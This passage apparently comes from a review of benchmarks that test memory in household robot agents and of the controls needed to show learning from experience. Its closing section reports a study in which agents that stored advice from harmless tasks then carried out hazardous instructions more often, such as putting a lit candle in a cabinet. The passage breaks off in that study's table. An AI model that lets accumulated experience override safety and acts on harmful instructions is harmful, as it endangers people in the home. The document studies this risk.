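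### Does useful memory have to be spatial?

Cai and colleagues conclude that spatially grounded 3D memory is "necessary" for an agent to become more accurate and travel less at the same time. Of the four agents, only 3D-Mem did both, and its 33-point gain is strong evidence that it used what it had carried over. But the experiment does not rule out that other kinds of memory could do the same.

Part of 3D-Mem's gain comes from its low score without memory. That score, 25.5%, was the lowest of the four and below the 33.5% that GPT-4 scored on OpenEQA without visual input, although the two tests used different models. In *ReExplore*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) ran 3D-Mem with an older model of similar size, reset it after each question and got 39.1%. They used fewer questions and had a fallback for missing answers, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the difference suggests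 that 25.5% is unusually low.

3D-Mem may gain more from memory than MemoryEQA because it sees much less of the house on each question. With its memory erased, 3D-Mem travelled 5.6 metres before answering, while MemoryEQA travelled 43.6. An agent that explores so little will often miss the answer, so it benefits greatly from anything it saw during earlier questions. Over ten questions with memory kept, 3D-Mem travelled about 26 metres in total, less than MemoryEQA travelled for a single question.

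MemoryEQA also remained more accurate than 3D-Mem, at 62.4% against 58.8%. But 3D-Mem travelled only about a seventeenth as far per question, which would matter a great deal to a battery-powered robot. The results therefore support a claim about efficiency better than one about accuracy.

To separate the effect of the form of memory from that of the amount of exploration, researchers could make 3D-Mem explore about 44 metres per question with its memory erased, or limit MemoryEQA to about 6 metres. If MemoryEQA with that limit gained as much from carried memory as 3D-Mem did, 3D-Mem's geometry would not explain the difference between the two systems.

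It is also unclear how much 3D geometry contributes to 3D-Mem's success. Cai and colleagues describe its memory as a point cloud, a dense set of points in space, with visual information attached. Yang and colleagues, however, present the system as an alternative to point clouds, which they consider demanding to maintain and difficult for current models to reason about. Their agent organises its images by position but answers questions from a few ordinary images. MemoryEQA also stores a position with every image, so both systems have spatial memory. They differ in which images they keep, how they retrieve them and when they stop.

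NavHarness provides some evidence that 3D memory is not strictly necessary. Its flat floor maps and written records improved both success rate and SPL on GOAT-Bench. GOAT-Bench tests finding objects rather than answering questions, but the two kinds of improvement are the same.

3D-Mem's own GOAT-Bench results are a more typical measure of how much its memory helps. Yang and colleagues used the 278-goal subset and ran a control that cleared the memory after every goal.

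| Model controlling 3D-Mem | Success, memory erased / kept | SPL, memory erased / kept |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.6% / 69.1% | 38.5 / 48.9 |
| A 7-billion-parameter LLaVA model | 40.6% / 49.6% | 14.6 / 29.4 |

The gain in success was about 10 points with either model, less than a third of the gain on Sequential-EQA. This may be a slight overestimate, since Zhang and colleagues got 65.1% when they ran the full GPT-4o agent on the same goals. The benefit is still substantial, and closer to the 14.7 points NavHarness gained from carried memory.

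### Five questions at a time on a real robot

Cai and colleagues also tested the four agents on a four-legged robot in a laboratory, a lobby and a hallway, and tested UniNavid on a roof terrace as well. In each place, each agent got five questions with its memory erased and five with its memory kept. The robot returned to the same starting point before every question.

| Agent | Correct, memory erased | Correct, memory kept |
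|---|---|---|
| ExploreEQA | 33% | 26% |
| MemoryEQA | 40% | 47% |
| UniNavid | 15% | 15% |
| 3D-Mem | 20% | 40% |

Each condition had 15 questions, and 3D-Mem's score doubled because it answered six correctly instead of three. Even if those were the only three answers that changed, three changes in the same direction would happen by chance one time in four. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that ExploreEQA's drop may be due to the small test, but they treat 3D-Mem's gain as confirming the simulation results, although it may be due to the small test too. The trials show that the agents can run on a physical robot, and MemoryEQA was again the most accurate.

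### Recordings from earlier days

Nothing in OpenEQA's houses changes between the recording and the question. *Enter the Mind Palace* (Ginting, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduces Long-term Active EQA, a test in which things do change. It has 150 questions about five places: two simulated houses, a simulated warehouse, a real office and a real construction site. The agent receives recordings of earlier visits to the place, some from months before, and can also explore the place as it is now. At each step, it can look up an old image, go to a new viewpoint or answer.

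Some questions are only about the past, such as whether the orange juice stayed on the counter overnight. Others, such as whether a package that arrived on Thursday is still in the same spot, require both old and new observations.

Ginting and colleagues' agent stores each earlier visit as a separate map of areas and viewpoints, with images and captions. A language model chooses which visits to consult, estimates which areas are most likely to contain the object, and then picks the images to inspect. The agent can stop consulting old visits when they would not change where it goes next. For example, if it already expects to find the object in one room, more memories of that room would not change its plan.

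In one question, the agent has to find a lost red backpack, which is on a sofa downstairs. The agent looked up 15 old images and travelled 6.6 metres to find it. With the early stopping rule, it looked up five images and travelled 5.7 metres. A comparison system that received 100 images and a complete tour of the house guessed that the backpack was in the entryway, where it had been two days before.

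Across the benchmark, the agent scored 65.0% and looked up an average of 23 old images per question. The best comparison system, a vision-language model given 100 images, scored 52.9%. With early stopping, the agent used about 16 images and scored 61.8%. All the comparison systems also had access to the recordings in some form, so the 12-point lead is evidence of better retrieval and exploration but doesn't show how much the recordings helped. The benchmark adds the problem that the history may be out of date, but it still supplies that history.

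A demonstration in a 1,000-square-metre office came closer to testing carried memory. A legged robot answered seven questions using recordings from ten earlier inspection runs. Ginting and colleagues report that this saved an average of 3 to 10 room searches compared with a robot without memory. However, none of the recordings came from answering earlier questions.

In one failure in the office, the robot had to find a desk that nobody had used in recent days, and it chose one that was in use. The desk had been empty whenever the robot passed it on its daily hour-long walk. The robot's recordings were accurate but covered only that hour, and it failed to account for the rest of the day.

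### Whether stored experience comes from the test houses

ReExplore and HIMM both use stored experience to answer OpenEQA's exploration questions. As in ALFWorld, a gain could come from applying lessons learned elsewhere or from remembering the places being tested, depending on where the agent got the experience.

ReExplore learns from completed practice searches. A language model summarises each search, analyses why it succeeded or failed, and condenses the result into two paragraphs of general advice. During a new search, the agent retrieves the five pieces of advice from past searches whose views and questions were most similar to the current ones. ExpeL uses a similar method in ALFWorld.

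According to the paper's appendix, the advice came from 164 questions in eleven houses, and the test used 41 questions in five others. (The main text gives 52 practice environments.) Zhang and colleagues reset the environment after every question. With GPT-4o, removing the advice lowered the score from 58.3% to 50.6%. This suggests that the agent carried over lessons rather than memories of places, but the evidence is weak because a difference of 7.7 points on 41 questions is only about three answers.

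General advice was less useful when the agent stayed in one house. On GOAT-Bench with GPT-4o, ReExplore reached 59.8% of its goals, compared with 65.1% reported for 3D-Mem in the same paper. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to a limited budget for refining their prompts. The difference would also make sense if remembering the house mattered more than knowing how to search houses in general.

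HIMM has two stores. One contains rules, such as what to do in a certain situation. A language model extracts these rules from practice searches by examining where the agent strayed from the correct route. The rules came from 184 training episodes for OpenEQA and 36 training houses for GOAT-Bench. The other store contains images and maps from past episodes. When a new episode begins, HIMM retrieves similar images and uses a vision-language model to judge whether they come from nearby locations. If they do, HIMM can use the old map to rule out some unexplored areas.

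Checking for nearby locations makes sense only if the store can include earlier visits to the current house. But Li and colleagues do not say which episodes were in the store during the OpenEQA test. If it included earlier test questions from the same houses, HIMM's 65.6% would be a score with carried memory, and it would be unfair to compare it with the scores of agents that start every question afresh.

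Without the stored episodes, HIMM's score fell from 65.6% to 60.9%, and its score weighted by path length fell from 48.7% to 41.1%. Without the rules, the scores were 62.3% and 47.2%. Li and colleagues conclude that the rules contribute more to accuracy and the episodes more to efficiency, but on these figures the episodes contributed more to both.

HIMM's lead over other systems is also uncertain because the scores being compared come from different sets of questions. ReExplore was scored on a few dozen questions, while Yang and colleagues obtained their scores on the 184-question subset. HIMM's 7.3-point lead over ReExplore may therefore partly reflect different questions, as well as any memory of the test houses.

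## Tasks that cannot be solved without the past

A robot that has forgotten where the mug is can search the house again, so memory mainly saves it time, as carried-over maps did for the first GOAT-Bench agents. But if someone asks for "my favourite cup" and there are two cups on the counter, searching won't reveal which one they mean, so the robot has to remember being told.

Several recent benchmarks build their tasks around missing information of this kind. Success on these tasks doesn't guarantee that an agent used its memory, because a robot choosing between two cups at random would be right half the time. Researchers therefore need to measure how often agents succeed without access to the relevant part of the past.

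### MEMENTO: the same task with a vaguer instruction

Kwon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied Agents Meet Personalization*, introduced MEMENTO, which gives an agent each task twice. In an example from Kwon and colleagues' poster at the ICLR 2026 conference, the agent first has to move a cup to the living room table, and the instruction adds that the cup is blue and is the user's favourite. This is the acquisition stage. In the later use stage, the instruction asks only for "my favorite cup". The scene and the goal are the same both times:

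φ(I_acq) → g

φ(I_util, h_acq) → g

Here φ is the agent's interpretation of what it has been told, and g is the goal, a list of objects and where they should go. The agent can work out the goal from the full instruction I_acq alone, but with the vaguer instruction I_util it also needs h_acq, its record of the first attempt. The drop in success rate between the stages measures how much worse the agent does when it has to rely on its memory.

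MEMENTO has 201 such pairs of tasks in 12 simulated scenes. Kwon and colleagues put a similar object near the target, such as a red cup beside the blue one, so that the agent couldn't succeed by picking up just any cup. Another 36 tasks, called joint-memory tasks, combine two earlier tasks, so the agent needs the records of both.

The tested agent produces its own history by carrying out the acquisition tasks, and the scene then returns to its starting state. The agent acts in the simulator, but it reads text descriptions instead of interpreting images and uses ready-made skills for movements such as picking things up. In the use stage, it receives five past records, and the researchers make sure these include the ones it needs.

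| Model | Full instruction | One memory needed | Two memories needed | Two memories, if each part were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 85.1% | 63.9% | 72% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.0% | 63.7% | 33.3% | 41% |
| Qwen-2.5-72b | 91.0% | 67.2% | 36.1% | 45% |
| Llama-3.1-70b | 90.0% | 66.7% | 8.3% | 44% |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 68.5% | 35.0% | 8.3% | 12% |
| Qwen-2.5-7b | 53.2% | 27.4% | 5.6% | 8% |

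These models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. GPT-4o's lead is partly due to task selection, because Kwon and colleagues removed 31 episodes that GPT-4o had failed five times in a row but did not remove tasks that the other models could not complete. Four students given the same five records completed all 20 of their tasks, so the records contained enough information.

Kwon and colleagues conclude that agents "fail to coordinate multiple memories", but they compare each joint-memory score with the average score on the two original tasks. This exaggerates the problem because an agent has to complete both parts to succeed. The last column of the table allows for this by squaring the success rate for tasks that need one memory. GPT-4o, Claude and the larger Qwen model each fell short of that estimate by only about three tasks out of 36. Llama-3.1-70b fell short by 13, which is much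 better evidence of a problem with combining memories. GPT-4o also clearly struggled when Kwon and colleagues joined three tasks. It completed 22.0% of them, compared with about 62% expected if the parts were independent.

### Object meanings and routines

MEMENTO distinguishes the personal meaning of an object from a routine. A mug might be a graduation gift, for example, while a "remote work setup" might involve several objects in particular places. All the models handled object meanings almost as well as full instructions when they needed only one memory, but they did much worse on routines. Both kinds of task involve moving similar numbers of objects, so the amount of work doesn't explain the difference.

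When a task depended on a user's routine, the agents in MEMENTO often relied on common sense instead of their records. Asked to set up a candle for a cosy evening, one agent put it on the TV table. It failed because the user's routine was to put the candle on a chair first and then on a table. In another case, an agent guessed correctly that an "afternoon refresh setup" meant a jug and a cup, so success in MEMENTO does not always show that an agent used its memory.

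When GPT-4o had 20 records and only had to identify the relevant personal information, it was right 96% of the time. When it had to act, its success rate fell as the number of records grew, so finding the right record was not the main difficulty.

The records also help in ways that have little to do with personal knowledge. The scene and goal are the same in both stages, so the right record shows the agent how it did the same task before, much like a retry in ALFWorld. In a test on 30 tasks, GPT-4o succeeded on 83.3% with full records but only 50.0% with just the earlier instructions. Those instructions already included the personal information, so the ten-task difference probably came from the rest of the record, such as where things were and which actions had worked.

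### EmbodiedMemory-Bench: four kinds of thing to remember

In *EmbodiedMemory-Bench*, Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) examined 100 failures by two models on EmbodiedBench and attributed 91 of them to four kinds of memory problem. They then built 2,554 episodes around these problems. In each episode, the model receives a history of earlier activity and a new task, which it must complete in at most eight actions in the simulator.

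| Task family | Episodes | What happens in the history | Later task | Gemini-3-Flash success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive Observation | 1,036 | A laptop is visible among other objects on a coffee table | Find the laptop | 67.0% |
| Dynamic Tracking | 1,052 | A book moves from a bed to a box, then to a desk | Find the book | 53.9% |
| Interaction Failure | 263 | An attempt to open the top drawer shows that it is locked | Use a different drawer | 60.5% |
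| Experience Generalization | 203 | Corrections show that a knife and a spoon belong in a drawer | Put a fork away | 75.4% |

To build each history, a program chooses connected rooms and runs the decisive event, which Liang and colleagues call the memory cue. A planner then adds unrelated activity before and after the cue. These distractor trajectories lengthen the history and typically put more than 50 steps between the cue and the final task. The program discards any distractor that touches an important object, gives away the answer or changes something the final task depends on. Objects can move during the history, but nothing relevant changes between the cue and the final task. Automatic checks and human reviewers rejected 143 candidate episodes.

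Gemini-3-Flash had the highest average across the four families, at 64.2%. Gemini-2.5-Pro scored 60.8%, the open model Qwen3.6-27B 58.2%, and GPT-5.4 56.8%. Some models specialised for robotics did very badly; Cambrian-S-7B completed fewer than 1% of tasks. Liang and colleagues did not test newer models such as GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4 Argon.

In the standard test, the model gets the complete history as text but sees only the current image. Passive Observation therefore tests whether the model can find a detail in a long written record, although Liang and colleagues describe it as a test of fine-grained visual memory. When they gave GPT-5.4-mini as many old images as would fit, its average on 800 episodes fell from 36.6% to 26.2%, while the input grew to about five times its original length.

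### Does success depend on the memory cue?

Liang and colleagues used the same 800 episodes, 200 from each family, to test whether the tasks depended on the past. They ran two models under four conditions: with the complete history, with no history, with only the cue replaced by a neutral record, and with a bare statement of the relevant fact. Replacing the cue is a more precise test than removing the whole history, because the model still has to process the same long record. The table shows GPT-5.4-mini's success rates.

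| Task family | Complete history | No history | Cue replaced | Relevant fact only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive Observation | 58.0% | 8.0% | 11.0% | 85.0% |
| Dynamic Tracking | 28.5% | 11.5% | 15.0% | 85.5% |
| Interaction Failure | 19.0% | 19.0% | 20.5% | 48.0% |
| Experience Generalization | 41.0% | 5.5% | 14.5% | 58.0% |
| Average | 36.6% | 11.0% | 15.2% | 69.1% |

Replacing the cue lowered the average by 21.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 17.8 to 25.0). For Qwen3-VL-8B, the drop was 11.1 points. These drops are strong evidence that both models used the decisive event in at least some of the tasks.

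The evidence is weaker for some families. In Interaction Failure, neither GPT-5.4-mini nor Qwen3-VL-8B did better with the complete history than with none. Telling the models directly which drawer was locked did help, so the information was useful, but they failed to use it when they had to find it in the history. About a fifth of GPT-5.4-mini's attempts succeeded anyway, perhaps because it sometimes chose a usable drawer by chance. In Dynamic Tracking, replacing the cue lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's score by only half a point.

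Liang and colleagues conclude that memory is "necessary information" for these tasks. For Passive Observation and Dynamic Tracking, this depends on the limit of eight actions. A request for the laptop names the object clearly, so an agent with no history could find it by searching if it had enough time. Memory would then only save time. But the ideal solution takes three actions, and the remaining five are too few to search several rooms thoroughly, so an agent without memory usually fails. A request for a favourite cup is different, because allowing more actions would not reveal which cup was the favourite.

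### What goes wrong in EmbodiedMemory-Bench

Liang and colleagues also classified 400 failures by GPT-5.4-mini, 100 from each family. In 61.3%, the model acted against evidence in the history, for example by going to an object's old location. In one Dynamic Tracking episode, a credit card had moved from the coffee table to a side table, but the model kept returning to the coffee table and then gave up. Most failures in the Interaction Failure family were reasoning errors, in which the model had the relevant history but did not work out what to do instead.

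Better memory would not prevent all of these failures. When given only the relevant fact from the history, GPT-5.4-mini still failed 30.9% of the time, about half its failure rate with the complete history.

Systems that manage memory for a model also have uneven results. With GPT-5.4-mini, TeleMem scored 72.0% on Dynamic Tracking, the highest of any system in the comparison, but only 4.2% on Interaction Failure. A high score on finding moved objects is therefore poor evidence that a system remembers which drawers are locked.

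### Questions about past actions, unseen changes and causes

Some tasks ask about the past itself. In *FindingDory* (Yadav, Ali and colleagues, 2025), a scripted agent with complete information about a simulated home moves between 2 and 11 objects. The tested agent then receives the script's images, positions and actions, and has to go to an object that "you did not interact with yesterday" or the one that took longest to move. Looking around the house would show where the objects are now, but not which ones the script had moved. (In the simplest category, the instruction just names an object, so searching could still work.)

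The histories in *FindingDory* contain 400 to 3,500 images. Yadav and colleagues found that vision-language models typically struggled with more than a few hundred at once, so the longer histories also test how an agent selects what to look at. In their baseline agents, a model picks an image from the history and a separate program navigates to the place shown in that image, so a failure can come from either part.

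*3DMem-Bench*, introduced in *3DLLM-Mem* (Hu, Hong and colleagues, 2025), includes tasks that require comparing objects in different rooms, such as finding the gift box that best suits a teddy bear. The history comes from random exploration and from action sequences that Gemini wrote and a simulator checked. The tested model then chooses high-level actions, which can change the environment. An agent could often go back and look at the gift boxes again, so memory mostly saves effort. On the hardest tasks with unfamiliar objects and settings, Hu and colleagues' system succeeded 27.8% of the time, compared with about 5% for the other methods they tested.

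In *WorldLines* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2026), things can change without the robot seeing them. A language model generates several days of household life, including conversations, and a program checks that each action is possible. The tested system receives only what the robot saw or heard before a cutoff time. It then answers 310 questions and writes 21 household plans without carrying them out.

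One *WorldLines* question concerns a coffee timer that Bob set to 04:00 by mistake and the robot corrected to 07:00. When asked for the mistaken time, the memory system Mem0 gave 08:30, Bob's usual weekend setting. Such errors can occur even when a system looks in roughly the right part of the history. Another system, A-mem, retrieved a relevant session for 84% of the questions but only 36% of the specific events needed to answer them.

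*EMBER-Bench* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses videos that people recorded while doing household tasks. At a certain point in a video, the model chooses the next action from four options. For 151 of these decisions, a second question reveals the correct action and asks which earlier event made it necessary. The model only answers questions, and the people in the videos made all the changes to the home.

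Without the earlier video, models answered 26.49% of the questions correctly, close to the 25% expected by chance. This is a good sign that the questions depend on the past, although the researchers had revised or removed questions that models could answer without the video. With the video, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 61.2%, the best of 16 models, while two people averaged 98.3%.

In *EMBER-Bench*, models were no more likely to choose the right next action when they had identified the cause (33.6% of cases) than when they had not (34.2%). They may have identified some causes by matching the given action to a similar-looking clip. Written notes about causes and their consequences helped models choose actions, raising the average score of six models by 13.0 percentage points, compared with only 1.6 for logs of completed actions. The models apparently had more trouble working out what past events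 meant for the present than keeping track of what had been done.

### Using a record and deciding what to record

In most of these benchmarks, someone or something other than the tested agent produces the history.

| Benchmark | Who produces the history | Does the world change afterwards? | What the model does |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMENTO | The tested agent | No, the scene returns to its starting state | Acts in a simulator |
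| EmbodiedMemory-Bench | A program and a planner | Nothing relevant changes after the cue | Acts in a simulator |
| *FindingDory* | A scripted agent | No, objects move only during the history | Navigates in a simulator |
| 3DMem-Bench | Random exploration and generated action sequences | Yes, through the model's own actions | Chooses high-level actions, answers questions and writes captions |
| *WorldLines* | A language model and a program that checks actions | Yes, objects can move after the robot last saw them | Answers questions and writes plans |
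| *EMBER-Bench* | People recording themselves | No, changes occur only in the recording | Answers questions |

Yadav and colleagues deliberately give every agent the same history. If each agent explored for itself, a low score could mean that it had remembered badly or that it had never looked in the right room. A shared history rules out the second explanation and makes the scores easier to compare.

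But supplying the history also removes part of the problem a household robot faces. In EmbodiedMemory-Bench's standard test, as with OpenEQA's recorded walks, the model receives the history with the task, and the history always contains the evidence. *Seeing, Maintaining, and Learning* (Guo, Jiao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent memory, distinguishes context, the information a model has in front of it, from memory, the mechanism that determines which information survives. Success with a supplied history shows that a model can use a record, but not that it can decide what to keep.

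Liang and colleagues tested part of that decision. Their memory system, EMem, reads the history one step at a time and chooses what to store before it receives the final task. With GPT-5.4-mini, it raised the average score from 35.3% to 58.9%. This is good evidence that EMem stored useful information from the history it was given, but it did not choose where to go or what to look at while that history was being made.

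MEMENTO's agents make their own histories, but they hardly have to choose what to remember, because the user tells them outright which cup is the favourite and the software saves the whole episode. Their scores also depend on how well they did the first time. When Kwon and colleagues replaced Llama-3.1-8b's own records with clean examples of successful attempts, its success rate on tasks that needed one memory rose from 35.0% to 59.2%. Poor records had caused much of its difficulty, though it also had trouble using good ones.

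To test whether an agent can decide what to record, researchers could give it limited storage and let it work in a house before telling it about a later task. They could then run that task with the agent's own record and with a complete recording of the same visits. A higher score with the complete recording would suggest that the agent saw something useful but didn't record it. If the agent failed with both, it might never have seen the necessary information or might have been unable to use it. Adding a plain statement of the relevant fact, as Liang and colleagues did, would help separate these explanations.

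## Which claims each kind of test supports

Two household agents can both score 60% but demonstrate quite different abilities if one started every task with an empty memory and the other had already done ten tasks in the same house. The table shows which claims a good score supports in each kind of test.

| Test | Reset between scored tasks | Where experience sits | Does the place recur? | Who gathered the history | Strongest claim a good score supports |
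|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single episodes (ALFRED, EmbodiedQA) | World and memory | Weights, and memory of the current task | Yes, but the agent has no memory of it | There is none | The agent can do such tasks in a place it does not remember |
| Retries (Reflexion) | World | Notes on failed attempts | Yes, with every object back in its starting position | The agent | Notes help the agent finish a task it has already tried, if it beats the same number of attempts without notes |
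| Transferred lessons (ExpeL) | World, while the lessons stay fixed | Lessons from practice tasks | Not by design | The agent, during practice | Lessons from practice help with new tasks |
| Task sequences (IVLN, GOAT-Bench, Sequential-EQA) | Neither, until the sequence ends | Carried memory | Yes | The agent, with some guidance in IVLN | Earlier tasks in a place help with later ones, if the agent beats its memory-erased control |
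| Supplied history (OpenEQA's recordings, EmbodiedMemory-Bench) | Memory, after which the benchmark supplies a record | Supplied history | Yes, the record shows the same place | A person, a script or a planner | The agent can find and use evidence in a record |
| Several sequences in one house (NavHarness's long deployment) | Neither, but the robot moves to a new starting point | Carried memory, including summaries | Yes, over several days | The agent | Older memories still help, if the agent beats a version that forgets them after each sequence |

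Lessons from practice can help a robot a great deal even when they aren't about a particular place. In *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons*, Yao, Zou and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra control a simulated robot and rewrite its own notes after each practice episode. They used only training scenes for practice, because feedback from the test scenes could have leaked into the notes. They then stopped updating the notes and tested the robot on 510 new scenes, where it succeeded 81.7% of the time, compared with 46.7% without the notes. This is strong evidence that the lessons transferred, although some test scenes had object layouts that also occurred in practice, so remembered positions may have helped a little.

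Guo and colleagues call an agent's memory "static" if the agent reuses it unchanged and "dynamic" if the agent keeps updating it. The robot's notes were static during the test, so the score does not show that the robot would keep improving.

*What Should Embodied Agents Remember?* (2026) describes a test that falls between those that supply a history and those in which the agent carries its own memory. A robot follows a script while its memory module records what happens, and the requests come only afterwards. A good score is evidence that the module can select what to keep before it is clear what will matter, but not that the robot could explore well by itself.

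A good score with a supplied record may also apply to only one kind of task. In *Spatial Memory by Agents, for Agents* (2026), robots used memories built from a single survey of a simulated house. A memory system designed by an AI agent let the robot reach its target in 58.3% of trials, compared with 10.0% for an existing system, ReMEmbR. But on questions about the house it scored 33.3%, slightly below ReMEmbR's 36.7%.

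### What ALFRED and EmbodiedQA scores leave open

An agent has learned from earlier tasks if it does better with what it kept than it would have done without it. For the task after task i, this gain is

gain = (expected score starting with m_i) − (expected score starting with m_0)

where m_i is the memory after i tasks and m_0 is an empty memory. ALFRED and EmbodiedQA measure only the second term. A high score on either therefore neither shows nor refutes learning from earlier tasks in the same house, because the test removes the opportunity. The same is true of a low score.

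For example, ESCAPE's 60.8% success rate in unseen ALFRED rooms doesn't show whether keeping its map between episodes would help. The rate could fall by as much as 60.8 percentage points or rise by as much as 39.2. Keeping the map might let ESCAPE complete every task, or might hurt its performance as badly as long histories hurt TourHAMT's. Even an agent that completed every task could still learn to take shorter routes.

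### The controls a learning claim needs

Measuring the gain requires both terms, and several things besides learning can make the first one larger.

| Control | Other explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Run the same tasks with memory erased between them | The agent would have done as well without memory |
| Allow the same attempts, steps and computation in both runs | The agent simply had more chances |
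| Repeat the test with the tasks in several shuffled orders | The later tasks were easier, or one order happened to suit the agent |
| Give the agent memory from another house | General advice, or any extra text, would have helped as much |
| Change the house during the test | The agent repeats old facts without noticing that they no longer hold |

The memory-erased run is the most important of these. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) recommends adding a run that gives the agent its full history as ordinary context. If a memory system beats that run, the benefit probably comes from how it organises or selects information. NavHarness passed a similar test when it outscored a single continuous conversation.

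Even a clear drop in success rate after erasing memory does not prove that the agent had used the stored facts, because erasing memory also changes the computation. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Luo, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested this on simulated robots that had to remember a colour. When they replaced the stored memory with a copy altered by the smallest possible numerical change, the outcome changed in 11.9% of trials. Swapping in a memory of a different colour had no clear effect beyond that of swapping in another memory of the same colour. The robots chose at close to chance level, so their behaviour depended on the memory but apparently not on the colour stored in it.

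Luo and colleagues also built ChainBench, in which a robot sees which of two drawers holds an object, does some unrelated tasks, and then has to open the right drawer. Memory raised success from 39.1% to 74.3%, the same rate as when the researchers told the robot which drawer to choose. The rate without memory is about half that, as expected from guessing. The remaining failures came from the robot's movements. This is good evidence that correct records can guide a robot's decisions, but because the records were curated, it is weak evidence about whether a robot would write good ones.

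Equal budgets matter most when agents can retry tasks. In *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026), an agent with a fixed memory solved 28 of 87 computer tasks in one attempt and 51 with up to four. When it could also update its memory as it worked, it solved 53, a difference of two tasks that could easily be chance. Someone comparing only 28 with 53 would have attributed to learning a gain that came almost entirely from extra attempts.

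Researchers have to run this control rather than calculate its result, because the calculation can be badly misleading. In *Hippo* (2026), an agent without memory succeeded in 64.3% of its attempts at web tasks. With eight attempts at each task, it succeeded at least once on 73.6% of the tasks. If the attempts had been independent and equally likely to succeed, that figure would have been almost 100%. The agent evidently failed some tasks on nearly every attempt.

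Task order can affect the scores of agents that keep their memory. In *Evo-Memory* (2025), the scores of simpler methods varied substantially depending on whether easy or hard tasks came first. Cai and colleagues used a single shuffled order for each scene, which makes their agents comparable, but the benefit of memory may still depend on that order. If an agent has to explore the whole house to answer the first question, memory will seem more useful than if the agent can answer from the doorway.

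Testing an agent with memory from another house helps to separate knowledge of a place from general advice. If that memory helps as much as the agent's own, the agent has probably not benefited from remembering the layout. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) reports a similar result for agents doing research tasks on energy systems. Three models reached similar final results whether their notes came from earlier tasks in the same series or from an unrelated series. A fourth did worse with the relevant notes.

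The run with the wrong memory should accompany the memory-erased run, not replace it, because the wrong memory can do harm. In NavHarness, Zhao and colleagues varied the note that a new conversation received when a search restarted. Success was 81.5% with the proper note, 72.9% with an empty one and 68.5% with a note from another task. Comparing only the proper note with the wrong one would put its value at 13.0 points instead of 8.6. (These notes passed between attempts at the same goal, so the experiment did not test memory of another house.)

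Wrong memories are not always worse than none. In *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026), erasing agents' saved notes lowered success by 14.1 points, while substituting another task's notes lowered it by 11.5. The control in *VibeMemBench* (2026) was an irrelevant passage about dumplings, the weather and a cat on a sofa. None of the three coding models tested performed better with it, so extra text alone could not explain the benefit of relevant experience.

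### A house where routines change and change back

Researchers can test whether a memory stays useful by changing the house and later restoring the earlier conditions, as Wang and Srivastava did in *How Should a Home Robot Update Its Memories When Human Routines Change?* (2026). In their simulated homes, a resident fell ill, recovered and later fell ill again. Some objects moved during each illness. For example, a glass was more likely to be by the bed than in the kitchen. The robot had to find objects by looking in up to three rooms, without being told about the illness.

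Wang and Srivastava measured how often the robot looked in the right room first for objects that had changed rooms. One simple method tried every room where the object had been seen, starting with the most recent. On the first day of the first illness, its accuracy fell by 59 percentage points from its average over the previous four days. On the first day of the second illness, it fell by only 31. The accuracy of a language model that kept only written notes fell by 51 and 48 points, respectively.

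They then deleted every sighting from the first illness and reran the rule. Its second fall was then about as large as the first, which is good evidence that the earlier sightings had caused the improvement. This control is more precise than erasing the whole memory because the robot keeps everything else it has learned. But the comparison covered only three homes and a few questions on each of the two days, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

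The written notes recorded where objects had gone but never that someone was ill. When the researchers told a robot the cause, a later update removed it from the notes in seven of eight runs. The robot had adapted to the first illness but had not kept the information it needed to know when to use the same knowledge again.

### A curve that rises without learning

Researchers often plot scores by position in a sequence to see whether agents improve with experience. Such a curve can rise even if no agent learns anything. Suppose half of the scenes in a benchmark have three questions and the other half have ten. An agent averages 40% on the shorter scenes and 60% on the longer ones, and its score within each scene stays the same from the first question to the last. The curve still rises from 50% to 60% after the third question, because only the longer scenes have a fourth.

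| Question | Scenes included | Score, memory kept | Score, memory erased | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | All | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 4 to 10 | Only those with ten questions | 60% | 60% | 0 |

The curve rises from 50% to 60% after question 3 because the harder scenes have no more questions. Subtracting the memory-erased score at each position removes this false improvement, since both runs include the same scenes.

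This problem can arise in Sequential-EQA, where the average at each position covers only scenes with at least that many questions. It could also arise in GOAT-Bench from the sixth goal on, because sequences there have between 5 and 10 goals. Cai and colleagues report the difference between the two runs at each position. For 3D-Mem, the difference in answer scores stayed positive as the sequences went on, while for the other three agents it alternated between positive and negative.

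The average difference can still rise after question 2 even if the benefit of memory stays constant within each scene. Suppose memory adds nothing in the short scenes but adds 10 points to every question after the first in the long ones. The average difference would be 5 points at questions 2 and 3, then 10 points from question 4, when only the long scenes remain. A claim that memory becomes more useful over time therefore needs a curve based on the same scenes throughout, such as only those with ten questions.

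### Whether safety results hold as memory accumulates

A safety test that starts an agent afresh for each instruction shares ALFRED's limitation. It measures only how the agent behaves without memories of earlier jobs, although a household robot will have such memories for most of its work.

The most direct embodied evidence comes from *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which used SafeAgentBench, a set of household tasks in the AI2-THOR simulator. Agents first did 269 harmless tasks and stored advice based on them, then received 269 hazardous instructions, each with up to three relevant pieces of that advice. When told to turn on a candle and put it in a cabinet, the agent retrieved advice about activating key objects and breaking tasks into steps, and planned to do as asked.

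With one memory system, all seven models carried out hazardous instructions more often after storing experience, by 3.3 to 11.9 percentage points. The researchers compared a second memory system with a control that replaced the stored advice with extra instructions of the same average length. The table shows how often five models complied with hazardous instructions before storing any experience, and how much the stored advice and the extra instructions each changed that rate.

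| Model | Compliance with no stored experience | Change with stored experience, in points | Change with extra instructions instead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 30.1% | +6.7 | −3.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 25.3% | +2.6 | −2.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.5% | +7.8 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o | 21.2% | +6.7 | +2.2 |
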